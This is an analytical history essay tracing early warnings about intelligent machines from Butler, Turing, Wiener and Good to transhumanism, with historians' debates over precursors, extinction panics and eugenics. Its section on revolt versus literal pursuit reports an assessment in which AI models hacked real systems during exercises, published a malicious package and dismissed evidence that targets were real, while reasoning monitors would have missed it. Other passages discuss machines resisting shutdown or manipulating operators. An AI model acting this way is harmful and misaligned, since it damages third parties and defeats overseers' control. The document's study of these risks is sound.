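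## What Turing, Wiener and Good took over and what they added

By 1950 Britain and the United States had a few working electronic computers, so people could ask Butler's question about machines that did some of the work of a mind. The best-known early warnings came from the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. There is little evidence that they got their worries from Russell, Haldane or Čapek. Turing and Wiener cited Butler, and Good mentioned science fiction without saying whose.

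### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951. One of them, "Can Digital Computers Think?", was broadcast on 15 May as one of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, a highbrow evening service. Broadcasts there typically drew about 90,000 listeners (Jones 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Turing said that people might keep intelligent machines subordinate by turning off the power at the right moments, but would still feel "greatly humbled". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

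Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from Manchester. He imagined machines that never die and that improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Turing knew the novel. He listed its three machine chapters among the references in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and his mother remembered it as a favourite of his youth. After his death, she guessed that it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Others in the debate knew it too. In June 1949 a Benedictine monk wrote to *The Times* about Turing's opinions and said that even materialists would have to guard against hostile machines "like Butler's Erewhonians".

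The writers of the 1920s barely appear. Turing's 1950 paper cites Russell, but only his history of philosophy, for a remark by Thomas Aquinas about souls. One of Turing's opponents, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays, brought up Čapek in 1952, when he suggested using Čapek's word "robot" for a device that imitates what people outwardly do without copying what goes on inside them.

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the two talks. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the takeover passages "comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, sees "gentle mockery" of frightened people, though with a serious side. The philosopher Bernardo Gonçalves thinks that Turing was satirizing intellectuals who expected machines to do everyone's work but theirs, and that he hoped learning machines would spread power more evenly.

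Turing clearly sounds mocking when he compares the threat from machines to the chance that pigs or rats will overtake us, and when he tells *The Times* in 1949 that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet. But citing Butler doesn't prove that Turing was joking, although Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* suggests that it does. The article says that Turing signals his irony by citing *Erewhon* and then adds the remark about pigs and rats, but the two come from different talks. Proudfoot also conflates the talks. She says that Butler was ridiculing opponents of the machine age, although Butler told Darwin that he was making fun of bad analogies.

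Gonçalves has better evidence, because Turing made much the same complaint for years. In a lecture in February 1947, he said that the experts in charge of computers might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people had more to lose than others from mechanical rivals. The hope of sharing out power is harder to find in the talks. In them, Turing says that intellectuals are probably wrong to fear unemployment, since they will have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. He then describes the machines taking control, but doesn't say that ordinary people would get any of it.

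Copeland's dismissal is harder to defend. Turing had argued in technical papers that machines could learn, and that nobody had shown a limit to what they could learn. Anyone who believes this has some reason to expect machines to surpass humans, and Turing said that the prospect "can give us anxiety". He probably meant the prediction seriously and was joking only about how people would react to it. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the first talk for *The Listener*, also treated it as serious, complaining that it misused the word "think".

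Turing's most useful addition to Butler was his argument that a machine can follow our orders without our having to "know what we are doing" when we give them. Douglas Hartree, who opened the Third Programme series, had assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that it does what we order, but he denied that this requires us to understand what we are doing, any more than a gardener has to understand how a seed germinates.

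Turing also expected people to teach such machines instead of writing out every step. In the *Heretical Theory* talk, he proposed giving a schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to treat whatever usually went with pleasure as desirable too, and it would learn to notice signs of the schoolmaster's anger. A machine taught this way could pick up aims that nobody chose. For example, it might learn to avoid signs of anger without caring about the lesson. Turing did not draw this conclusion, and he never said what machines in control would want.

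### Wiener and the wish that comes true

Wiener had closer ties than Turing to the writers of the 1920s. He arrived in Cambridge in 1913, aged 18 and with a Harvard doctorate, to study logic under Russell, who advised him to read Einstein. This was ten years before *Icarus*. Haldane became a friend in the 1930s. In *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines, Wiener says he stayed mainly with Haldane on a visit to England in 1947 and talked to Turing on the same trip. These ties show that Wiener knew Russell and Haldane, but not that he took any argument from *Icarus* or *Daedalus*.

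Wiener drew openly on Butler. He began a lecture in late 1959 with Butler's predictions and said that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" was coming nearer as machines improved, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. But in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he had written that nobody in Butler's time could have understood how automata behave, and that Butler's warnings were figures of speech.

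Wiener used stories about magic to make his own argument. In 1949 an editor at *The New York Times* asked him to describe the coming machine age, then turned down two drafts. The essay stayed out of print until Markoff (2013) wrote about it for the same newspaper. In the second draft, Wiener uses "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a magic paw for £200. The father then receives £200 from the local factory as compensation for his son, who was killed by its machinery. Wiener thought machines would grant wishes in the same way, doing what we ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

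He published the idea in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argues roughly as follows.

1. People give a machine a purpose, in terms that the machine can use.
2. The stated purpose omits some of what they want, because they take it for granted or cannot put it into words.
3. A capable machine finds ways to achieve the stated purpose that they did not think of, and some of these sacrifice whatever they left out.
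4. The machine may act too fast for them to notice and stop it.
5. So they need to be sure in advance that they have given it the purpose they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

One of his examples is a machine that plans a war by learning to win war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a plan that counts as a victory under those rules but loses the country. Nobody in this example has the bad purposes that worried Russell, and the machine doesn't rebel.

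This danger had appeared in fiction slightly earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947). Its machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Wiener turned this kind of story into an argument about ordinary engineering.

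The fourth step is essential because it connects misalignment with loss of control. A badly chosen purpose is usually just a nuisance if people can stop the machine and restate the purpose.

The first step is less secure than it looks, because Wiener assumes that a machine will pursue the purpose its makers put into it. The coin-collecting agent's training rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, but the agent still learned something else. Turing's schoolmaster fits that problem better.

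Later researchers read Wiener's paper. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, quotes it in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he compares the problem it describes to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Wiener had used Samuel's program, which learned to play checkers, as an example of a machine outdoing its designer. Samuel replied that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer supplied.

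This is a good answer to *R.U.R.*, since nothing in a checkers program corresponds to Radius's wish to be the master of people, and nobody had given a reason why a faster computer should develop such a wish. It does not answer Wiener well, because the monkey's paw in his example can do harm without a will of its own, and a machine that returns only what people put into it will also return their mistakes.

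Samuel's remark about intentions that follow from other intentions also supports Wiener's argument. Telling a machine to win at checkers gives it a reason to capture pieces, whether or not the programmer mentions them, and giving it a long task gives it a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. This is a simple form of the instrumental convergence thesis, and it doesn't require the machine to have any will beyond the programmer's.

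Samuel's own program also raises a difficulty for his argument. After eight or ten hours of practice, it could learn to play better than he did. Samuel had supplied the rules, a list of features that might make a position good, and a method for adjusting how much each feature counted, but not the final adjustments. He was right that no magic was involved, but as Turing had told his listeners nine years earlier, a programmer can put something into a machine without knowing what will come out.

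### Revolt or literal pursuit

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four cases in which the company's Claude AI models broke into other people's computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

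In July, Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. According to the September assessment, the causes were biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm).

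In the most serious case, a model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated while it published a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed the package. When researchers re-ran parts of this episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real, but it usually continued when the researchers re-ran that episode.

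Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination between models, so Čapek's picture of a revolt fits badly. Wiener's picture fits much better, because the instructions asked for the secret information and did not say which systems were off limits. The model in the worst case also looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Samuel would have had to say that its intention to do this derived from the programmer's intentions.

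Wiener's account explains only part of what happened. The monkey's paw has no information about what the father would mind losing, whereas the model in the worst case had plenty of evidence that it was attacking strangers and produced reasons to discount it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found them only later by searching its records, so speed was not the main obstacle to stopping the models.

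Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its models were not pursuing secret goals, so the independent investigation it has arranged with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, will be a useful check. Inferring aims from a model's written reasoning is also risky. According to Anthropic's July account, the new monitors it tested, which read this reasoning, would have missed the worst case because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

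### Good's explosion

Good worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war. In 1965 he published the argument that Burden and colleagues treat as the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
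4. The better machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Luciano Floridi's essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* dates the fear of evil, ultraintelligent machines to this passage, but Turing's talks came earlier, and Butler wrote about a century before it.

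Good did not claim to be the first to think of machines improving machines. He remarked in the same paper that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. What F-2 does to F-1 in Campbell's "The Last Evolution" would justify that fear, but Good named no authors there, so he may or may not have read Campbell.

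In earlier fiction, Wright's machines designed their offspring, and Campbell's did so within minutes. Good added a reason to expect this. Campbell only asserts that F-1 can build something better than itself, whereas Good defines his machine as better than people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so his machine could design better machines than people can.

Good guessed that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

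The weakest step in Good's argument is the one from better machines to an explosion. Suppose that each machine designs its successor, and that the first improvement is worth 10 points on some scale of ability. If each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the total approaches 20 points but never passes it. If each is a tenth larger than the one before, 50 rounds add more than 11,000 points. Good's definition doesn't determine which pattern to expect, because that depends on whether designing a better machine gets harder faster than the designers improve.

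In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that there might be a critical size for automata. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he says that automata below this size can produce only simpler ones, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself. Good used the word "explosion" in 1959, when he wrote that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

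Good's proviso about docility is easy to overlook, and Gray (2023) omits it when quoting the passage in *The human era is ending*. The proviso is circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would need to trust it before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

Good saw part of this difficulty in 1970, when he explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people must consider the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. Stapledon's rebels had the same problem, because the attendants who could have cut the power to the great brains were devoted to the brains. Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments works only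 if the operators are still willing to do it.

Even in theory, it is hard to specify how a machine should value being shut down. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others on a machine that always chooses the option it values most. If the designers give shutdown too low a value, the machine resists being shut down. If they give it too high a value, the machine tries to make people press the shutdown button. A machine that is indifferent to shutdown has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" covers these problems but doesn't solve them.

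Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that man's survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 passage that Gray quotes, Good wrote about himself in the third person and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Gray calls this a radical change and explains it by machines rewriting their own programming until nobody could control them, but the passage Gray quotes gives only competition as the reason. Good had already considered extermination in 1959, so he seems to have changed his estimate of the odds more than his idea of what could happen. Competition was an old argument by then. Spengler had made it about industry and armies, and in 1966 a writer named Cade made it about government, arguing that major nations would have to hand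 control to machines or be dominated by nations that had.

### From Bernal to Bostrom

A second line of influence runs from Bernal and Stapledon to the transhumanists, and some of it is easy to document. In the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon credits Bernal's "fascinating little book" with some of his ideas about artificial planets. In the novel, he also describes whole solar systems surrounded by light traps that catch their suns' energy.

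The physicist Freeman Dyson made this idea famous. In June 1960, four weeks after Wiener's paper and in the same journal, he suggested that astronomers look for the waste heat of civilisations that had enclosed their stars. People now call such a structure a Dyson sphere. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he says he took the idea from Stapledon. He had also read Bernal closely. In 1972 he gave a lecture in Bernal's honour in London, borrowing Bernal's title *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, and proposed that people settle on comets and breed trees that could grow there.

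The novelist Arthur C. Clarke acknowledged both Stapledon and Bernal. He found Stapledon's *Last and First Men* in a public library as a boy and later said that no other book had affected his imagination as much. In 1948 he invited Stapledon to address the British Interplanetary Society. He called Bernal's essay "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made" and discussed it in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter on the obsolescence of man. In that chapter, Clarke expected intelligent machines to succeed us and thought that serving as a bridge to something higher would be a noble purpose.

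Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Clarke's novel of the same name mentions Good among the scientists whose work led to the computer HAL. In the novel, HAL is supposed to inform the crew truthfully but has orders to conceal the purpose of the mission from them. The conflict makes him unreliable, and he starts killing when the crew plan to disconnect him. The plot involves both the problem of bad instructions, which Wiener raised, and the problem of switching a machine off, which Good raised.

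Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, drew heavily on Good in a 1993 essay predicting a "singularity", a point beyond which progress becomes too fast to follow. By then the two lines of thought had begun to merge. Transhumanists, who hoped to outgrow the human body, had started the Extropians mailing list in 1991. According to lukeprog, its members discussed many ideas that Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public. Transhumanists were thus among the first to worry in detail about being killed by machines.

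"A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) discusses Haldane, Russell, Bernal and Stapledon, and quotes Good, so Bostrom, who wrote it, knew the older books, but that doesn't mean he got his arguments from them. His best-known example, a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips, takes Wiener's point to an extreme. His claim that such a machine would resist interference built on recent work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He could have taken the scale of the human future and the hope of changing human nature from Bernal and Stapledon, but not the case for expecting a machine to ruin them.

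One reason lukeprog gave for compiling his timeline was the remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere. He reported finding none. Later writers may have already passed the old arguments on to him, or they may have come up with the same arguments independently.

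## How historians have judged these precursors

Lukeprog searched the older writers for ideas he could still use. Historians have asked other questions, such as how people came to think about extinction at all and what the writers of the 1920s hoped to achieve by predicting it. They disagree about whether these books form a tradition and how much the writers' support for eugenics should count against the books.

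### Extinction as a discovery

Moynihan (2020) makes the largest claim. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, he calls the realisation that humanity could vanish for ever "one of the most important discoveries humans have ever made", and says that current work on existential threats continues a project more than two centuries old.

His argument depends on what people believed earlier. Ancient philosophers described catastrophes that destroyed whole peoples, but they assumed that nature would eventually replace anything it lost. Even after astronomers showed that the Earth was one of several planets, educated Europeans usually assumed the others were inhabited too. Immanuel Kant said he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. If minds like ours existed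 throughout the universe, they would continue elsewhere after humans died out.

In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) names three sciences that undermined this confidence. Geology revealed the Earth's violent past, the study of populations treated humanity as one vulnerable species, and probability theory let people estimate remote dangers. In 1773 the French astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the Earth. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague destroys humanity and the rest of nature carries on.

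Moynihan places the writers of the 1920s in a period of "cosmic loneliness" from 1800 to 1950, when many people accepted that extinction was possible but few thought it urgent. He credits Haldane and Bernal, in about 1930, with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about existential risk, space colonies and human enhancement. That credit is fair for space and enhancement but generous for existential risk, since Bernal only mentions in passing that a civilisation on one planet is vulnerable.

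According to Hear This Idea, Moynihan openly dislikes "suspicious" history, which uses the past to discredit present values, and he looks for cases of clear progress. Extinction is a good case because people who expected humanity to reappear elsewhere had no evidence for it, and giving up such a belief is progress.

It is harder to see a single project in this history. On Moynihan's own timeline, a theory that the universe was stable delayed research on large catastrophes for over a century from the 1830s, and after 1859 early ideas about evolution made people worry more about degeneration than extinction. Those who later returned to the subject could have done so without knowing about Lalande.

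In *Human Extinction* (2023), the American philosopher Émile Torres, who once contributed to research on existential risk and now opposes much of it, tells the story without treating it as a project. Torres divides Western history into five "existential moods", or general attitudes to whether and how humanity might die out. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most people thought humanity was indestructible, partly because of Christian belief. Thermodynamics then made humanity's end look certain but distant. Nuclear weapons brought a fear of self-destruction, and evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs brought a fear of nature. Since about 2000, new technologies have persuaded many people that the worst is still to come.

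The mood of a period can change without anyone continuing earlier work, because a new danger frightens even people who have never read about the old ones. But describing a period by its usual mood can hide the exceptions. Churchill's 1924 essay dates from a period when doom usually seemed distant, but it was about weapons he thought might soon exist.

Torres also separates the science of extinction from its ethics. Someone could accept every estimate of the danger and still think extinction bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved. On that view, nothing terrible would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children, whereas Sidgwick thought this would be the greatest conceivable crime. Moynihan's "discovery" combines the scientific and ethical questions. Lalande could calculate the odds of a comet collision, but he could not have determined by calculation whether the unborn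 generations counted as a loss.

### One conversation or several

Taylor and Dorin see modern debates about AI as part of a conversation that has lasted more than 150 years and keeps returning to whether machines will take over, what dependence on them will do to people's bodies, and how people will spend their time. They also show that such ideas were circulating early. George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), includes a dialogue about machines that reproduce and evolve. Asked where he got these ideas, the narrator says they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Butler thought Eliot had taken them from *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated.

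These writers were partly in conversation, since Forster, Turing and Wiener all acknowledged Butler, but most of that conversation consisted of replies to him. Hardly anyone could reply to Marshall, because his paper stayed unpublished for more than a century. The recurring topics are weaker evidence of a conversation, because people who had never read each other could have had the same thought after visiting the same kind of factory.

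In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner gave the best-known warning about looking for precursors. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer who made remarks, based on Aristotle, about the ruler who carries out laws and the people who make them. Modern scholars argued about whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, which holds that political freedom depends on keeping these two roles apart. But the thinking behind that doctrine began about two centuries after his death, and his remarks are not about freedom. Skinner concludes that Marsilius cannot have meant to contribute to the debate about the separation of powers, and that even the scholars who denied him the credit were wrong to treat the question as sensible.

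Skinner thinks that historians who search for "anticipations" end up giving past writers marks for clairvoyance. He also objects when they say that a writer failed to reach a later idea, because "Failing presupposes trying". He wants them to work out what a writer could have meant to tell the readers of the time. It follows that they cannot describe a writer as doing something if he could not have understood that description of what he was doing.

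Russell passes this test easily, because in 1924 he would have agreed that he was warning people about science in the hands of ruling groups. Čapek is a harder case. Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, says that the worry about fitting thinking machines to human values first appeared in the early twentieth century, and then discusses *R.U.R.* Čapek could have understood that description, and Helena's hope that robots with souls won't hate people comes close to it. But it is a poor account of what he was trying to do, since he complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots.

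Butler is even harder to judge because he may have been joking. Skinner points out that old texts may contain jokes that contemporaries would have recognised instantly, and Butler told Darwin that his own theory of a machine takeover was absurd. A historian who presents him as the first person to fear intelligent machines has therefore probably misread him. Turing could still take the argument seriously, whatever Butler intended.

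Two people can write for different readers and still face the same difficulty, so Skinner goes too far when he says there are "no perennial problems in philosophy", only individual answers to individual questions. Russell in 1924 and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in 2025 had different weapons in mind, but they all asked what rivals would do if one power were about to win control of everything. A good objection to one answer may also work against the other. Whether premises support a conclusion also doesn't depend on whom the author was addressing. We can therefore say that an old text contains a later argument, provided this is a claim about the argument and not about what the author intended.

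Claims about influence need more evidence. Skinner complains that historians notice a likeness between two books and then suppose that the later author had the earlier one in mind. By his standard, Butler's influence on Turing and Stapledon's on Dyson are secure, because Turing and Dyson named their sources. The evidence supports several short chains of influence like these, but people put together the longer list of precursors afterwards. For example, Bostrom's history of transhumanism discusses Good alongside Haldane and Russell, but this does not show that Good learned anything from them.

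### Rival political programmes

In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) give a political reason to doubt that the older books are early versions of present views. They trace transhumanism through three pairs of writers. Haldane and Bernal wanted science to help replace capitalism and the system of separate states. During the Cold War, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", rejected socialist planning and hoped that education and cultural exchange would unite the world. The Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, thought computer networks would let everyone take part in decisions and would make governments unnecessary.

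The last pair are the British philosopher Max More, who wanted markets to operate without the state, and Bostrom, who wanted governments to cooperate against existential risks. By then the movement's centre had shifted from Britain to the United States, and its main hopes lay in computing as well as biology. One of More's associates proposed founding a free society in international waters until space travel became affordable.

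People with similar hopes for the species had very different ideas about who should be in charge. Bernal looked to a future Soviet state, not to capitalists, to produce humanity's successors. The idea therefore doesn't depend on today's assumption that private companies will build such minds. Skinner thought the real use of old texts was to show people that some of their own arrangements are accidental.

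Bell and Taillandier also find that nearly all these writers expected more from changing human nature than from improving institutions, and gave a leading role to a small group of experts or entrepreneurs. This makes the label "socialist" less informative than it sounds. Bell and Taillandier describe socialist transhumanism as a route to an egalitarian future, which is hard to reconcile with Bernal's human zoo.

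Their subject is transhumanism, so they mention Russell only briefly, as a critic, and leave out Butler, Wiener and Good. They explain why people proposed such different successors to humanity but say less about why anyone came to fear machines.

### Panic or experiment

Harper thinks the 1920s went through an "extinction panic", a short period of intense pessimism about the human future. He calls such panics elite panics, which prominent people create when social change threatens their position. Churchill was moving to the right when he wrote about weapons, while Haldane and H. G. Wells were socialists, but Harper says all three believed that people are naturally vicious and will destroy themselves.

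Harper's main objection is to fatalism. He recalls a dinner at which a student, certain that society was about to collapse, asked whether she should buy guns. People who believe disaster is inevitable have no reason to work for better laws or treaties, so their prediction may help bring it about. But he says some Cold War fears were well founded, and he wants governments to take AI and other existential risks seriously.

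Some of the writers Harper cites fit his account badly. He quotes Haldane's warning about atomic weapons but leaves out that Haldane thought people were very unlikely to build them. Haldane also expected destructive weapons to push people towards world government. Russell's prediction of ruin was conditional, and Churchill's essay was hopeful enough that supporters of the League of Nations distributed it. Spengler, who advised people to stay at their posts and perish, is a much better example of the attitude Harper dislikes.

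Harper also gives little evidence about ordinary people. He says the public was gripped by the belief that humanity might soon end, but he quotes politicians, scientists and famous novelists. These quotations can support an argument about elites, but they can't show how many other people were frightened.

One of his less famous cases is Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor who was so disturbed by *R.U.R.* that he decided to build a benevolent robot. He finished it in 1928 and called it Gakutensoku, meaning roughly "learning from the laws of nature". It could write and change its facial expression.

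Max Saunders takes almost the opposite view in *Imagined Futures* (2019), his history of the To-day and To-morrow series. He presents the books of the 1920s as progressive writing that moved beyond post-war disillusionment and the Victorian fear of degeneration. He is most interested in their method. Authors working to Ogden's formula often joked or wrote in the voice of a future historian, and the next author could disagree, as Russell did with Haldane. Saunders thinks modern forecasters, who rely more on committees and computer models, could learn from this.

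Saunders read the whole series, including the volumes on clothes and swearing, so he has better evidence about its general mood than Harper, who selected writers who mentioned extinction and naturally found them gloomy. But Saunders's description doesn't fit Schiller's *Tantalus*, which is full of the fear of degeneration that the series is supposed to have left behind. The anthology Saunders edited in 2025 omits *Tantalus*. Its readers will still find selective breeding in *Daedalus*, but they will miss Schiller, the most committed advocate of selective breeding among the four best-known writers on the human future.

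### Whether survival proves anything

Harper takes some comfort in humanity's survival so far. He says that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last, and that people "don't appear to be very good" at predicting doom.

Humanity's survival is a good argument against anyone who was certain of disaster by a particular date, but a much weaker one against someone who thought disaster was possible. If ten successive generations each faced a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the probability that all ten would survive would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Even if all ten had accurately warned of that risk, the most likely outcome would be that no extinction occurred.

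Only survivors can look back on a prediction of human extinction, as with Russell's forecast of nuclear war. If a thousand copies of the Earth had each faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from 1924, about 366 would still have people on them a century later. With a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, about 990 would. An essayist on any of those inhabited planets could truthfully write that all predictions of human extinction had failed so far.

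Survival still favours the lower risk, by about 2.7 to 1 in this example. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such reasoning. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people tend to underestimate certain dangers because the worst cases would have left no one to observe them. Teruji Thomas has replied that survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way. Even on Thomas's view, one century of survival is weak evidence for telling a small risk from a very small one.

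Fears that would have left survivors are easier to judge. Schiller expected intelligence to decline and it apparently didn't, so his alarm looks exaggerated. Churchill expected a bomb that could destroy a town, and people built one within twenty-one years. Calling both fears part of the same panic hides this difference. Harper also says that, contrary to some predictions from the 1920s, machines did not supersede human labour. He was writing in January 2024, and his judgement could still go out of date, unlike a judgement about a failed prediction for 1950.

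The warnings may also have changed what happened. Harper cites the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed less than a year after Churchill's essay, as proof that people can act. If the essay and others like it helped bring about the protocol, they were useful warnings and deserve some credit for the lack of a disaster. Otherwise, the protocol is not evidence that panics recede because people come to their senses.

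### The quarrel over eugenics

Harper's *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), a review of Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020), reports that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. Harper thinks the omission is deliberate. Moynihan describes Haldane's ideas about selective breeding as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". He also compares Haldane's artificial wombs with later feminist proposals, without mentioning that Haldane wanted them partly for selecting parents. Harper says the "bioenhancement" Moynihan recommends is often eugenics under a new name.

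Harper gives plenty of evidence that the two subjects were connected. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby announced that "eugenics is going to save the world". Anthony Ludovici, a translator of Nietzsche who also wrote for the To-day and To-morrow series, favoured some form of legal infanticide. In a 1928 lecture the doctor Charles Bond compared the poor to cancer cells and suggested that the survival of the race might depend on the rich having more children. Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself".

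Most of these people feared decline more than extinction. Bond, for example, complained that the poor had too many children, which is a worry about decline. Moynihan's timeline similarly distinguishes degeneration from extinction. This distinction is some reason for a history of extinction to cover Bond only briefly, but it does not justify leaving eugenics out of a discussion of Haldane, whom Moynihan treats as one of the founders of the subject.

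Moynihan does not seem to have replied to the review directly. In a 2020 interview, the year before the review appeared, he said that Enlightenment thinkers often applied their universal principles only to certain groups, with criminal consequences, but that their failure to live up to an ideal does not discredit it. This defends equal rights well, because a slave owner who proclaims that all men are equal is breaking his own principle, but it is a poor defence of eugenics, because an official who sterilises people he considers unfit is acting on eugenic principles.

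Harper argues that people who want to save the species should know what earlier people with that aim were willing to do. In one example unrelated to breeding, he describes how Huxley told a crowd in New York soon after Hiroshima that dropping a few hundred atomic bombs on the polar regions might usefully melt the ice and improve the climate. Harper doesn't say that a fear must be false because eugenicists shared it, or that present researchers are villains. He calls it hyperbolic of Torres to say that Bostrom's philosophy contains all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe.

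These arguments depend on their eugenic claims to different degrees. Russell's argument about rivalry and weapons hardly depends on them. Schiller's point that knowledge accumulates faster than bodies evolve holds without them, but his forecast of decline and his remedy do not. The undergraduate in *Daedalus* relies on them for his belief that artificial wombs saved civilisation.

The same test can be applied to later writing. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes the possibility that talented people will have too few children, which also worried Schiller. Bostrom thought it unlikely to matter, because test scores had been rising and genetic technology would arrive long before natural selection had much effect. His arguments about nuclear war and artificial intelligence don't depend on this possibility.

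Eugenics is a stronger objection to some of the remedies. Bell and Taillandier report that Bostrom would let parents choose their children's genetic features and have the state subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones. This is far from compulsory sterilisation, but officials would still have to decide which traits were beneficial, as their predecessors in the 1930s felt confident they could. Supporters of eugenics also differed in their politics. Haldane attacked other eugenicists for treating social inequality as natural, and Huxley argued in his 1936 lecture that eugenicists should want to abolish national sovereignty.

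The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres went further than Harper in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), arguing that the effort to build general artificial intelligence comes out of a eugenic tradition. This is partly true, since transhumanists read Bernal and Huxley and some of them went on to write about AI. But companies also want profits and governments want military advantage, so both would have reasons to build such systems even without Huxley's influence.

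Some people inside the field accept much of the history. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it indisputable that efforts to prevent extinction have racist and eugenic precedents. But it rejects as farcical the claim that transhumanism and eugenics are the same, and complains that critics look at the roots of longtermism and ignore what longtermists now do.

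Readers of the post then argued about who benefits from the work. One said that extinction would kill people of every race, so preventing it benefits them all. Another asked what would happen if a nearly all-white group of very rich people survived in bunkers. Humanity would continue, but most people would have gained nothing. *Noticing the skulls* added a less hypothetical case: many donors and researchers have moved from global poverty to long-term causes. It called this choice defensible but admitted that it could harm poor people now alive. A person can therefore want to prevent extinction and still object to how others try to do it.

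### Who chose the precursors

The historians' choice of texts affects all these disputes. Taylor and Dorin say they searched mainly in English and may have missed works in other languages. They also mention a possible bias towards gloomy stories, because most of the authors were young white men. Eliot was an exception: she was 59 when her dialogue on machines appeared.

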